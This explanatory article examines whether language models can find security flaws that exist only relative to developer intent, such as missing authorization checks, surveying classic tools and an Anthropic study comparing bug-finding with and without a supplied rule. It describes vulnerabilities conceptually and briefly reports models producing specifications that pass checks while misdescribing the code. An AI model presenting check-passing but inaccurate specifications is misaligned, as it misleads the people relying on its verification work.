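# Whether language models can find flaws that exist only relative to what the developer intended

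## What does it mean for a flaw to exist only relative to intent?

A security vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone misuse it. Many vulnerabilities are errors in any program that contains them, so automated tools can search for them using rules written once. Others are flaws only because they conflict with what the developer intended. The same code can be a serious flaw in one application and correct in another, and often no document records which behavior the developer had in mind. To find such a flaw, someone has to know the intended behavior, which people have mostly learned by reading the code or trying out the program. Large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code, can read the same material, and researchers have begun to measure how well they infer what a developer intended.

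*ABSENTIA* (2026), by Duarte, Oke and colleagues, illustrates the difference with two routes, the addresses or operations through which a web application accepts requests. Both are in the same file of an invoicing application, behind the same login check. The first searches the invoices by pasting the words a user typed into a command written in SQL, the language of database queries, so a user who types fragments of SQL can change the command itself. This is an SQL injection, and the repair is to send the typed words separately, so that the database handles them only as data. The second route takes an invoice number from the web address and returns the invoice with that number. No line compares the invoice's account with the user's, so anyone with a login can read any invoice. The repair is to add a condition to the query requiring that the invoice belong to the user's account.

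The search route is wrong in any application, because text from a search box should never become part of the command. The invoice route is wrong only if invoices are private. Duarte and colleagues point out that the same code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared.

### Authentication, authorization and the access policy

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines whether that person may perform a specific action on a specific object. The login check in the example performs only authentication. The access policy is the rule that determines which users may act on which objects, whether or not anyone has written it down. Broken access control is the class of flaws in which a program lets someone do what the policy forbids.

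MITRE, a nonprofit organization, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Its entry *CWE-862*, "Missing Authorization," covers programs that don't check whether a user is authorized to access a resource. In the entry's example, a bulletin board verifies a user's name and password, then displays whichever private message the user requests by number, so any member can read every other member's messages.

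A check can also be present but wrong. Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), from a company that sells a code scanner, gives the example of a route that receives an organization number and an invoice number. The code verifies that the invoice belongs to the organization but not that the user does, so an outsider who supplies a matching pair of numbers gets the invoice.

An insecure direct object reference, or IDOR, is a flaw that lets a user reach another person's object by supplying its identifier. The invoice route has this flaw, which is also called broken object-level authorization. MITRE suspects in *CWE-639* that the second term is somewhat broader, while Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) treat the two as synonyms in *Suspected Until Inspected*.

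A business-logic flaw is code that runs as written but breaks a rule of the activity it serves. The examples in *Business logic vulnerability*, from the web-security nonprofit OWASP, include a shop that hands over the product before verifying the transaction and a company where nobody reviews transactions above $2,000. OWASP separates business-logic flaws from missing security controls and complains that people use the label for anything a scanner cannot find. MITRE's *CWE Grouping* on business-logic errors, however, includes insecure direct object references (IDOR), where an application doesn't check whether a user is allowed to access the record they request. This difference hardly matters for detection, because telling either kind of flaw from legitimate use requires knowing a rule of the application.

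Broken access control ranks first in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), as it did in the 2021 edition, while injection ranks fifth. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one of the 40 weakness types in the category. That figure is probably too low, because automated tests do badly on this class and OWASP acknowledges that its data largely reflects what the industry can test automatically. Yang and colleagues note that object-level access-control failures also rank first in OWASP's separate list for programming interfaces. In November 2025, an access-control flaw in OpenReview, a site that many machine-learning conferences use for anonymous peer review, revealed who had written, reviewed and overseen more than 10,000 submitted papers. According to Duarte and colleagues, people who obtained the data then harassed reviewers and offered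 them bribes.

### The policy and the code as two relations

The intended policy can be written as a relation, permitted(user, object), which is true when that user may act on that object. The code defines a second relation, allowed(user, object), which is true when the running program would in fact grant the request. The security flaws are the pairs for which allowed is true and permitted is false:

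violations = { (user, object) : allowed(user, object) and not permitted(user, object) }

The opposite mismatch, where the policy permits access but the code refuses it, is also a bug. It locks people out of their own data but doesn't expose data to anyone who shouldn't see it.

Suppose the invoicing application has three users and four invoices. Ana owns invoices 1 and 2, Ben owns invoice 3 and Chloe owns invoice 4, and each invoice is private to its owner. The faulty route returns any invoice to anyone with a login, so the code allows all 3 × 4 = 12 user-invoice pairs. The policy permits only 4 of these, so the other 8 are violations.

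| | Invoice 1 (Ana's) | Invoice 2 (Ana's) | Invoice 3 (Ben's) | Invoice 4 (Chloe's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | permitted | permitted | violation | violation |
| Ben | violation | violation | permitted | violation |
| Chloe | violation | violation | violation | permitted |

If the application is meant to share invoices among all its users, the policy permits all 12 pairs and the same code has no violations. An intermediate policy might let staff of the same company read each other's invoices. If Ana and Ben work for one company and Chloe works elsewhere, this policy permits 7 pairs and the code has 5 violations. A developer who assumed strict privacy and added the owner-only condition would remove all 5 violations, but would also block 3 requests that the policy permits (Ana's for invoice 3, and Ben's for invoices 1 and 2). Semgrep similarly warns that an automatic fix for a false alarm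 could break a feature that works as intended.

Reading the code reveals at most the allowed relation, and even that can be hard to work out. The invoice route is faulty only if nothing elsewhere in the application already restricts callers to their own invoices, so anyone who says a check is missing is making a claim about the whole program. The permitted relation has to come from outside the code, or from clues in the code about what its author wanted.

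Real policies also distinguish between operations. A user may be allowed to read a document but not to delete it, so Yang and colleagues rank a caller's authority over an object as none, read, write or full. Their definition of correct authorization requires a check before the access takes effect, on every path through the code. The check must be made for the authenticated caller, cover the object being accessed, end the request if it fails, and be strong enough for the operation. Programs break each of these conditions in practice. Some, for example, check only for read permission before running a command that writes. The definition leaves out share links, which by design give access to anyone who holds the link. Ownership alone can't distinguish a person using such a link from an intruder.

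### Why nothing signals a wrong permission

In software testing, an oracle is whatever shows that an observed behavior is wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a function that takes a record of what the tester did and how the program responded, and accepts or rejects it. A specification, which states what the program is supposed to do, can serve as an oracle. Without a specification, testers rely on what the survey calls implicit oracles, which use facts true of nearly all programs. A crash is the standard example. If a program writes past the end of its reserved memory and stops, the tester can call that an error without knowing what the program is for.

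Fuzzers depend on this implicit rule. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of random inputs and watches for anomalies. Barr and colleagues explain that this works because the rule usually holds for every input. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) discusses testing compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, and observes that anyone can generate naive random inputs, but it is hard to know whether the output is correct.

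If Ben requests invoice 1, which belongs to Ana, the database finds it, the route returns it, and the server reports success. Ana gets exactly the same response when she requests it herself. An oracle that rejects only crashes would accept both requests. In Barr and colleagues' terms, this oracle is unsound because it accepts behavior that an all-knowing judge would reject. A fuzzer using it could try a million invoice numbers and record only normal operation.

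Most fuzzing in practice relies on crashes as its oracle. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) inspected 1,068 fuzz drivers, the small programs that pass random inputs to the code under test, from Google's OSS-Fuzz service for open-source projects. They found that 63.9% relied on crashes alone, and only 18.9% checked anything about what the tested library was supposed to do. Many fuzzers add memory sanitizers, which catch misuse of memory as it happens, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in web browsers, notes that these cannot detect logic errors. Neither source is about invoicing applications, but the same explanation applies to them. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) states that general-purpose oracles do not detect IDORs and business-logic flaws because these cause no crash and no failed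 compilation.

Researchers have devised oracles that detect much more than crashes. One of them, ternary logic partitioning, tests database software. In SQL, a condition is true, false or, because of missing data, unknown for each row of a table. Three queries that each select the rows for one of these cases must together return the same rows as a query with no condition, and any discrepancy reveals a bug. This works for any SQL database because the rule follows from the definition of SQL. The definition of "invoice", however, doesn't determine who may read one. The nearest equivalent test for access control is to send the same request from two accounts and compare the responses. This can show that the code lets both Ben and Ana receive invoice 1, but not whether Ben should receive it.

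Pattern-based scanners, which search source code without running it, have the same difficulty. To find injection flaws, they trace whether text from a request can reach a dangerous operation without first being made safe. A rule for this, once written for a programming language, applies to every application in that language. Two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, also have authorization rules. These look for a particular web framework's usual guard, but they do not check whether it is the right guard for the object it protects. Duarte and colleagues ran both scanners on 30 published access-control flaws in 25 open-source projects. Neither scanner found any of them. Semgrep raised 6,398 alarms, of which 66 concerned the right file or route, but none of those 66 described the flaw.

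MITRE rates automated static analysis as highly effective against IDOR but of only limited use against missing authorization. The IDOR entry describes a search for paths from user input to data access, and such a path exists in the invoice route whether invoices are private or shared. A scanner can therefore list every place where a program looks up an object by a number from the request, but it needs the policy to tell the faulty lookups from the harmless ones. The result on 30 real flaws, half of them IDORs, shows better than MITRE's rating how scanners perform without the policy. Those scans used general rule sets. Semgrep notes that a team can write a rule for its own application's checks, but the team then supplies the policy and the scanner only applies it.

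### Clear, conflicting and undecided intent

When no automatic oracle exists, the last resort is a person who knows something about the informal expectations and norms around the program. Programs differ in how much there is to know, and three cases need separate treatment.

In the simplest case, the intent is clear but unwritten. In an example from MITRE, the interface shows each user only their own invoices, but the query behind it returns any invoice whose number it receives. Nobody wrote that invoices are private, but there would be little reason to limit the list this way if they weren't. Semgrep found an application in which every request for a project's documents passed through a function that, judging by its name, validated access to the project. The function was empty except for a comment that it would be implemented in the next version. In cases like these, there is one plausible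 rule for who may access what, and the difficulty is recovering it, either by reading or by statistical inference from the rest of the code.

In other cases, the evidence of what the developer intended conflicts. Another of Semgrep's examples has two nearly identical routes. One returns a user's full record, including home address and passport number. The other has "public" in its name and returns only the username and email address. The second route is safe on the article's assumption that this information is public. Without that assumption, the name suggests that the developer meant to expose the data, but many people would consider an email address private. The invoicing application would pose a similar problem if it recorded an owner for every invoice but its help page said that colleagues could see each other's invoices. The code would then have 8 violations or 5, depending on which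 evidence one believed, and anyone who reported a flaw might end up disputing with the developer whether the behavior was intended.

Sometimes the developer never decided who should have access. MITRE notes that authorization weaknesses can arise when developers adapt a single-user application for many users. While Ana was the only user, every invoice was hers, so nobody considered who else might read them. Once Ben has an account, permitted(Ben, invoice 1) is neither true nor false, and reading can't settle it because nobody decided. A convention can supply an answer, such as the "default deny" that MITRE recommends, which forbids anything not expressly permitted. Most developers would probably agree with that answer for invoices. But if an office notice board had also started out with one user, the same convention would classify every notice read by a colleague as a breach.

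## What evidence of the intended rule do code and documents hold?

Liu, He and colleagues observe in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) that developers rarely document a web application's access policy, and that the source code is often its only real specification. To recover a clear but unwritten rule, a reader then has to infer it from code that may also break it, and decide which lines express the rule and which violate it.

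### The traces that intent leaves

The most direct evidence is a check on a similar route. Suppose the invoicing application also has routes for downloading and deleting an invoice, and both check that the invoice belongs to the user's account. Somebody wrote those checks on purpose, so the viewing route probably lacks one by accident. The download route is better evidence than the delete route, because a company might well let colleagues read an invoice that only its owner can delete.

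Yang and colleagues list five forms of such checks. The code may compare the object's owner with the caller, restrict a database query to the caller's own rows, call a permission function, confirm that one object belongs to another (such as a comment to its post), or admit only users with a certain role, such as administrators. The syntax differs between languages and frameworks, and the check is often in a different file from the route.

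A check can be good evidence of intent even when it restricts nobody. In one business-intelligence platform, Yang and colleagues found a route for deleting access tokens, the credentials with which other programs log in. The route calls a permission function to check whether the caller may delete the token, but it describes the token using the caller's own identity, so the function approves everyone. The developer plainly meant to restrict deletion. When the researchers asked a language model whether the route restricted deletion, the model cited the call to the permission function as its evidence. The call is decent evidence of who the developer meant to let delete the token, but it doesn't show who actually can.

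An ownership field in the data model is weaker evidence. An application may record which account each invoice belongs to only so that it can print a name at the top. In *Finding Security Bugs in Web Applications* (2016), Near and Jackson examine MediumClone, a small blogging application in which every post has an author. Anyone may read a post, but only its author is supposed to change it, so the author field supports a restriction only on editing.

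Programmers also leave evidence in names and comments. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues call such conventions "latent specifications", features that programmers use to tell each other what they mean and that a tool can also read. In the Linux and OpenBSD kernels, for example, programmers gave recognizable names to the variables that record whether a call came from a user's program, and the researchers' tool used those names to avoid false alarms. Assertions, which stop a program if a stated condition fails, are more precise. Names and comments can go out of date without anything breaking, and they can differ greatly from what the code does, as with the empty function that Semgrep found, which was named for a validation that nobody had written.

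A test in which Ben requests Ana's invoice and must receive a refusal is nearly as good as a written rule, but few test suites include one. Near and Jackson point out that programmers tend to test the standard uses of an application and often ignore other ways of reaching the data. A missing refusal test is therefore poor evidence that the developer wanted to allow the access.

The user interface can fill some of that gap. In *Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (2010), Felmetsger, Cavedon and colleagues describe a forum program that shows the "edit" and "delete" links only to moderators. The server never checks who sent an edit or delete request, so any logged-in user can change or remove any post. The hidden links reveal the rule that the server fails to enforce. This pattern is common because developers assume that people will use only the pages provided.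 Near and Jackson found that the vast majority of the flaws they discovered were unreachable through the normal interface. Still, a missing link doesn't always indicate a rule, since a designer may leave one out just to keep a page simple.

Past fixes are strong evidence of the intended behavior on the routes they touch, since the developer has already judged the earlier behavior wrong, but they are weaker evidence that the remaining code is right. When Liu and colleagues had language models repair known access-control flaws, one patch happened to close a second flaw that had gone unnoticed for more than three years.

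### Inference from inconsistency

Engler and colleagues developed a method that uses this kind of evidence to find errors in operating systems, where most rules came from the uncoordinated work of hundreds or thousands of programmers and almost nobody had documented them. They used each programmer's code to infer what that programmer must have believed, then looked for beliefs that conflicted.

Some code shows for certain what the programmer believed. A programmer who reads the data at a memory address must believe that the address is valid. One Linux driver tests whether an address is empty and, if it is, reads from it anyway. The code therefore treats the address as both empty and valid, and the tool can report an error without knowing which belief is wrong.

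Other patterns might be coincidences. If a program calls one function and then another, the programmer may believe that the calls belong together, or the calls may be adjacent by chance. The researchers provisionally assumed that every such pattern was a rule, counted how often the code followed it, and ranked the exceptions. A pattern that holds 999 times out of 1,000 is probably a rule, and the single exception is probably an error. One of the patterns they list is that a given security check must come before a given operation, which is the kind of rule at issue in access control.

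They rank the exceptions with the z statistic for proportions:

z = (e/n − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

For the invoicing application, n would be the number of routes that open an invoice and e the number that check ownership first. The constant p0 is the share one would expect, which Engler and colleagues typically set at 0.9. The top of the fraction measures how far the observed share lies above or below p0. The bottom is the standard error, the amount by which a share from a sample of this size typically varies by chance. With one unchecked route out of 20, and then one out of 200:

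19 of 20: z = (0.95 − 0.9) / √(0.09/20) = 0.05 / 0.067 ≈ 0.7

199 of 200: z = (0.995 − 0.9) / √(0.09/200) = 0.095 / 0.021 ≈ 4.5

Both applications have a single exception, but the second provides far more evidence that the exception breaks a rule. The score gives only a ranking, not the probability that a flaw is real. The researchers first treated every pattern that scored above a fixed cutoff as a rule, but a low cutoff produced too many false alarms and a high one turned up nothing interesting. So they ranked the individual error reports instead, read from the top, and stopped when too many were false.

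The method worked well on kernels because they contain thousands of calls to the same functions. In Linux and OpenBSD, it found 195 errors where programmers had forgotten to check whether a function call failed, with 37 false alarms. A web application may have only five routes that open an invoice, and if four of them check ownership, the z score for that rule is about −0.7.

The formula also treats each route as a separate decision, which can overstate the evidence. If a developer copied one route 199 times, the copies reflect only one decision about who may see an invoice. Programmers copy mistakes too. Engler and colleagues found one memory error that somebody had pasted into seven places.

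The method cannot detect a mistake that is made everywhere. If none of the 20 invoice routes checks ownership, there are no exceptions to report, and the statistics support the conclusion that invoices are open to all. The result is worse if the developer repairs one route after a customer complains. Engler and colleagues recommend also testing the opposite of each rule, and 19 of the 20 routes now fit the rule that no check belongs there, so the test flags the one correct route as the likely error.

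If a rule applies in only one place, such as an application's single route for changing a customer's bank details, there is no similar code from which to infer it. Even when most routes follow a rule, comparing them can't show whether a route that departs from it is an error or a deliberate exception, such as a route that returns only the public part of a user's profile.

### Tools that applied the idea to web applications

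Researchers who applied this idea to web applications needed a substitute for the kernel's thousands of similar calls. Felmetsger and colleagues used the application's behavior, assuming that people who follow the links and fill in the forms normally are using the application as its developer intended. In their tool, Waler, a program called Daikon records the values of variables during this use and proposes invariants, which are conditions that held every time. One invariant might be that the user is an administrator whenever a certain page runs.

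Most of the proposed invariants only reflect what the person happened to do. Daikon proposed 81,832 invariants for one message board. Waler therefore keeps an invariant only if the code checks it on at least one path to the same point in the program, and reports a flaw if another path lacks the check. It makes an exception for invariants that equate a value in the user's session (the server's record of who has logged in) with a value in the database, such as the author of the post being edited. Waler keeps these even if no code checks them, because such equalities are rarely coincidental.

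That exception partly solves the problem of a mistake repeated in every route. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each edit only their own invoices while Daikon is recording, the recorded behavior follows the ownership rule even though no route enforces it. But the recording would show the same pattern if the company shared its invoices and the three happened to edit only their own that day.

Felmetsger and colleagues tested Waler on four real applications and eight student projects. They report 29 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the real applications (the figures in their results table add up to 30) and 18 in the student projects, with eight false alarms in total. In an online store, four of 45 administrative pages checked that the visitor was logged in but not that the visitor was an administrator. The z statistic for 41 of 45 is only about 0.2, so a ranking by majority would have placed these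 four real flaws low on the list. Waler, by contrast, needs only one path with the check and one without it.

Waler produced no alerts for the message board with 81,832 proposed invariants. When the researchers read the code, they found that the board asked for a password at login but ignored it, and published a list of all its users with their private information. Waler missed both flaws because the recorded behavior was consistent with the code.

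An administrator's page and a customer's page need different checks, so comparing checks across the whole application raises false alarms about both. Son, McKinley and Shmatikov's tool *RoleCast* (2011) addresses this by comparing checks within each user role. It assumes that developers put the code for different roles in different files. It finds the operations that change the database and the variables that decide whether the program reaches them. It then groups the ways of reaching these operations so that the groups share as few files as possible, and treats each group as a role. If at least half of the cases in a role check a variable, the tool counts that variable as part of the security logic and reports the cases that don't check it.

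On 11 applications, RoleCast found 13 vulnerabilities with 3 false alarms. Without the division into roles, it would have raised 34. When Son and colleagues required nine-tenths agreement instead of half, the tool missed all three vulnerabilities in one of the applications. One false alarm came from a news site that adds one to a story's view count whenever anyone reads it. That operation changes the database without a login check, but it doesn't need one. If a role contains only one case, RoleCast has nothing to compare it with but still reports it as a possible flaw. It checks only operations that change data, so it would not examine a route that just shows Ben an invoice belonging to Ana.

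Near and Jackson gave up the majority vote and built SPACE, a tool that compares an application with a catalogue of seven common access patterns. These patterns say, for example, that owners may read and change what they own, anyone may read public objects, users may update only their own profiles, and administrators may do everything. Near and Jackson assume that most developers want one of these patterns for each type of object and want it applied uniformly. A person first tells SPACE which of the application's types correspond to users, owned objects and so on. This took the researchers 15 to 25 minutes per application. SPACE then works out every way in which the code lets someone read or change data and reports any that no pattern allows.

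Near and Jackson took the 50 most-watched applications on GitHub written with Ruby on Rails, a web framework. Thirty of them had some access control, and SPACE found 23 flaws in eight of these, with 10 false alarms. In MediumClone, it found that people who hadn't logged in could change any post. The developer had forgotten to enforce the rule that users may change only their own posts anywhere in the code, so there was no correct route to compare the others with. Near and Jackson note that their earlier tool, which looked for inconsistencies, would have had difficulty with this case.

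The catalogue doesn't always match what the developer intended. Several false alarms came from applications with an unusual but sensible rule, like a photo manager that lets users leave feedback on photos they don't own. SPACE also misses flaws when the intended rule is stricter than the catalogue's. If an online shop means to hide saved card numbers even from its administrators, SPACE will accept code that shows administrators the numbers, because the catalogue lets them see everything. Near and Jackson looked for such stricter policies in their sample and found none, but the sample included many abandoned and toy projects.

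### When there is a document

A document could state the intended rule directly. Felmetsger and colleagues considered comparing applications with their requirements and design documents, but rejected the idea because such documents are almost never available for web applications. Companies may instead write help pages for customers, guides for programmers who connect to the service, or tables of staff roles.

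To use such a document, a tester has to turn its prose into a rule about users, operations and objects, find the routes that perform those operations, and compare them with the rule. If a help page states that colleagues can see each other's invoices, then permitted(user, invoice) is true when the user and the invoice's owner work for the same company. This settles which invoices Ana, Ben and Chloe may read, but not whether colleagues may also change an invoice, whether an outside accountant counts as a colleague, or whether Ben keeps his access after he leaves. To fill these gaps, the tester still has to infer intent, though the document provides a better starting point.

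Even when the rule is written down completely, someone still has to check whether the code enforces it. The eight student projects that Felmetsger and colleagues tested all followed the same assignment, which described a message board and its security rules. The students knew the rules, and most took care to restrict the right pages to logged-in users, yet six of the eight projects had flaws. Often the program detected an unauthorized request but carried on, because the student had left out the statement that ends the function. Other projects had a second way to reach a restricted operation.

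Liu and colleagues tested whether language models could repair 46 real access-control flaws from six widely used applications, given the code and a written description of each flaw. One program tried to exploit the flaw again after the repair, and other tests checked that legitimate uses still worked, so a patch that refused everybody would fail. Working in a single turn, eight models repaired 37.68% of the flaws on average. Two simple scaffolds, programs that help a model apply its patch and find the relevant code, raised the average to 66.03%. The coding agent Claude Code did best, at 78.99%. The gain from the scaffolds suggests that many of the failures happened because the models wrote patches that didn't fit the code or hadn't seen enough of the program, and had little to do with misjudging intent. The models also had an advantage over someone searching for flaws, because the description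 told them which access was wrong.

A technical standard is better evidence of the intended rule than a help page, because many teams have agreed to implement it and their versions can be compared. Engler and colleagues suggest checking whether different Unix systems test the same inputs and return the same error codes for operations defined in the shared POSIX standard. In *A Security Policy Oracle* (2011), Srivastava, Bond and colleagues compare the permission checks in independent implementations of the standard Java libraries, which still had missing checks after 15 years of development. Such a comparison can reveal a check that one team forgot everywhere if another team included it, but an ordinary invoicing application has no independent implementation to compare against.

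When a document and the code disagree, at least one is wrong, as with two conflicting beliefs, but the conflict alone doesn't show which. If the code lets Chloe read Ana's invoice and the help page limits access to colleagues, the likely explanation is a missing check. If the code refuses Ben, the company may have tightened its policy and forgotten to update the page, or a developer may have locked him out by mistake. An outdated rule can also survive inside the code. Engler and colleagues describe a commercial system in which a function that could once fail had changed so that it never returned. Four places in the program still checked it for failure, and programmers had copied those checks into newer code as the correct way to use the function, so a tester who went by the number of examples would have learned the old rule.

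When code and documentation disagree, the order in which they were written can help show which reflects the intended rule. A help page written after the last change to a route is better evidence than one written before it, and a test or recorded fix that agrees with either the code or the page can help decide between them. Engler and colleagues also see their inferred rules as a way to check whether a specification still describes the code, so the comparison may lead to a correction in the document.

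### What general knowledge adds

All of these methods except SPACE look for the rule inside the application or in another version of it. SPACE uses outside knowledge: seven patterns that two researchers wrote down, which a person has to match to each application. A language model's training text describes far more kinds of application than any such catalogue, and the model can often do the matching itself. It can recognize that an invoice normally concerns a seller and a customer, that a patient's medical record is for the patient and the staff who treat them, and that a public profile is for everyone, though the passport number stored beside it is not. Liu and colleagues argue that models can also reconstruct an unwritten policy from names, comments and similar modules in the same project. They offer this as a reason to expect models to do well at repair, but their experiment doesn't test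 this ability separately.

General knowledge is most useful when a majority vote among routes can't reveal the intended rule. If the invoicing application has only one invoice route, or 20 with no check on any of them, the vote yields either no rule or the wrong one. A model can still suspect a flaw, because most businesses keep their invoices private. But if a company shares its invoices on purpose, a model that relies too heavily on this convention will report a flaw that isn't there. In that case, the model has to give the help page, the interface and the other routes more weight than the convention.

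## Can models work out the rule themselves, or only check one they are given?

To find a flaw of this kind, a model must work out the rule and notice where the code breaks it. In the invoicing application, the rule is the permitted relation. A model that can only check code against a rule is still useful, but a person has to write the rule down for it.

In *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), Anthropic tests its own Claude models on logic bugs, which occur when software conflicts with the implicit rules, or invariants, that govern how it should work. The study compares working out a rule with checking a given one by running the same search with and without the rule.

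### The same search with and without the rule

The researchers collected 21 fixed bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that nine came from the database engine SQLite, eight from the PNG library image-png, and four from compression programs (three from zstd and one from Brotli). In the "blind" trials, the model received only the source code from before the fix. In the "informed" trials, it also received the invariant that the bug violated.

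In each run, the model submitted up to 1,000 inputs for the program as its answer. After the run, a grader tried the inputs on the program with and without the fix, and counted the bug as found if the two versions gave different results. Each method had three runs at each bug and needed to find it in only one.

For past bugs, this grading makes up for the lack of an oracle because the fix shows what the developer intended. It would work for the invoice route too, since only the repaired version would refuse Ben's request for Ana's invoice. But the grading doesn't show why the model chose an input. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the invariant, but with 1,000 tries, an input chosen for some other reason might occasionally trigger the bug.

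The researchers compared four methods. In agentic code review, the model reads the source code for flaws, choosing at each step what to look at next. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the program always obeys its rules, and any step it can't justify points to a possible bug. No computer checks the argument. In model-assisted fuzzing, the model writes checks that the fuzzer uses as its oracle. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, like x in an equation. An engine collects the conditions x must satisfy for the program to take a particular path, then solves them to find an input that breaks a stated rule.

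With the model Claude Mythos 5, the methods found the following numbers of the 21 bugs:

| Method | Rule withheld | Rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

Fuzzing and symbolic execution did badly even when given the rule. In the symbolic execution trials, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading the code, so the engine was a bigger obstacle than the rule. Fuzzing probably failed because few inputs trigger these bugs, and a fuzzer with the right check still has to generate one of those inputs.

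The researchers also had nine models do blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. In *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) adds that Claude Opus 5.5 found 13.

Some of this progress may come from memorization, since all 21 bugs were public and a model could have read about them during training. The researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code, and according to Antipov, the newer models recall some of them. This helps most in the blind trials, because the model can recall the rule instead of inferring it. Memorization therefore makes newer models look better at inference than they are and narrows the gap between the blind and informed scores. Memorization alone is unlikely to explain a rise from one bug to 15, but with only 21 bugs,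 a few remembered ones could account for the difference between two neighboring models.

### What the gap measures

Code review missed ten bugs when the model wasn't given the rule and one when it was. Once it knew the rule, the model could therefore understand the code well enough to construct a triggering input for at least nine of those ten bugs. The gap may reflect a failure to infer what the developers intended.

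But a supplied rule also shows where to look. Suppose a compression program damages empty files, and the supplied rule is that an empty file must survive compression and decompression unchanged. Any model can work out without the rule that decompression should restore the original file. The rule adds that empty files are the case to check, which narrows the search from thousands of places where the program might go wrong to the few lines that handle empty files.

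Another result suggests that where a model looks matters a lot. Antipov reports that the models found 316 other bugs in the old versions of these programs, 189 of them already known or fixed. None counted toward the blind scores, because the grader accepted only inputs that revealed the one bug under test. A model could therefore infer a rule correctly, find a real violation and still score zero. But the 316 bugs come from all the models and methods combined, so some probably came from runs where the model started with a rule.

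The informal proofs are better evidence that working out the rule is itself a bottleneck. Supplying the rule raised the number of bugs found by 13 for proofs and by nine for code review. A model writing a proof has to choose a statement to prove, and if the statement is too weak, the model can prove it and learn nothing about the bug. A reviewer can sometimes notice a mistake without stating any rule, for example because two copies of the same calculation differ. That would explain why proofs found three fewer bugs than review without the rule and one more with it, although these differences are too small to rely on.

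So the gap of nine to 13 bugs is best read as an upper limit on how many bugs this model missed on this set because it failed to infer the rule. A trial in which the model was told the faulty function but not the rule would separate the two explanations. If the model then found nearly all the bugs, its main difficulty was knowing where to look.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies to access control. None of the 21 bugs was an access control flaw, and the rules for these programs are unusually easy to know. Brotli and PNG have published standards, and anyone who knows what a compression program is for can state its main rule. Access control should be harder because its rules depend on what the company decided, such as whether Ben may read Ana's invoice. However, a web application has a limited list of routes, and a model can go through them one at a time and try to work out who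 should be able to use each, which should make the task easier. Benchmarks built from real authorization flaws are a better guide to whether access control is harder overall.

### New bugs and rules that were already public

Anthropic's researchers also looked for bugs that nobody had reported. They found the most in programs whose main rule is public. The Linux kernel lets users load small programs into it, but its eBPF verifier must first reject any that could misuse memory. Using the informal proofs, the researchers found more than 100 violations of this rule. In one that dates from 2020, according to Antipov, the verifier relied on a valid memory address never being zero, but applied this to a comparison of only 32 bits. An address has 64 bits on most current machines, so half of it can be zero when the whole is not.

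The programming language Rust is meant to guarantee that code written without the keyword "unsafe" never touches invalid memory. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked Claude to prove this and got dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert and had people who know the language confirm the example before reporting it. In both projects, Claude knew from the start what was supposed to be true, so the results show great skill at checking a rule but give little evidence of whether Claude can work one out.

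Two other finds came from code review and are closer to the problem of unstated rules. One was in a program that runs with full administrative rights and helps Finder, the macOS file manager. Any local user could make it change a system file's owner. Apple has since fixed the flaw, which it attributed to a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of two operations. The other was in Caliptra, an open-source hardware security module that verifies a device's firmware before loading it. An attacker could replace the firmware after it was verified but before it was loaded. Even without documentation, a reviewer can infer that ordinary users shouldn't take over system files and that a device should load the same firmware it verified, because the purpose of each program leaves little room for any other answer.

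If the rule is precise enough, a model can prove that code follows it as well as look for violations. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, which it can't do for the informal arguments in the December study.

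A checked proof shows only that a theorem follows from certain definitions and assumptions, not that it is the right theorem to prove, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that specifications need expert attention, but their examples support the point. In one, researchers gave a model a deliberately wrong step of arithmetic, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct result is 9 × 5 = 45. The model translated the step into formal language and declared x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Proving that everyone who passes the ownership check owns the invoice would tell us equally little about the invoicing application,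 because that can be true even if the viewing route never runs the check.

Models can also replace the program's own rule with a familiar one. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a data store that keeps copies on several machines, implements Raft, a published protocol. Claude returned essentially the description from the appendix of the Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across several leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code. General knowledge helps a model guess what a program is for, but Claude relied on it here instead of reading the program.

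### An agent that writes and tests its own rules

The new bugs in Linux and Rust were found by applying a few well-understood rules to very large programs. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an agent using Claude Opus 4.1 instead has to propose the rules itself, for thousands of ordinary functions that its task doesn't discuss.

It relies on property-based testing, in which a programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to look for a counterexample. For a function that sorts a list, the property might be that no item in the result is smaller than the one before it. This resembles fuzzing, except that the oracle is the property rather than a crash. Programmers use the technique less than ordinary tests because good properties are hard to think of.

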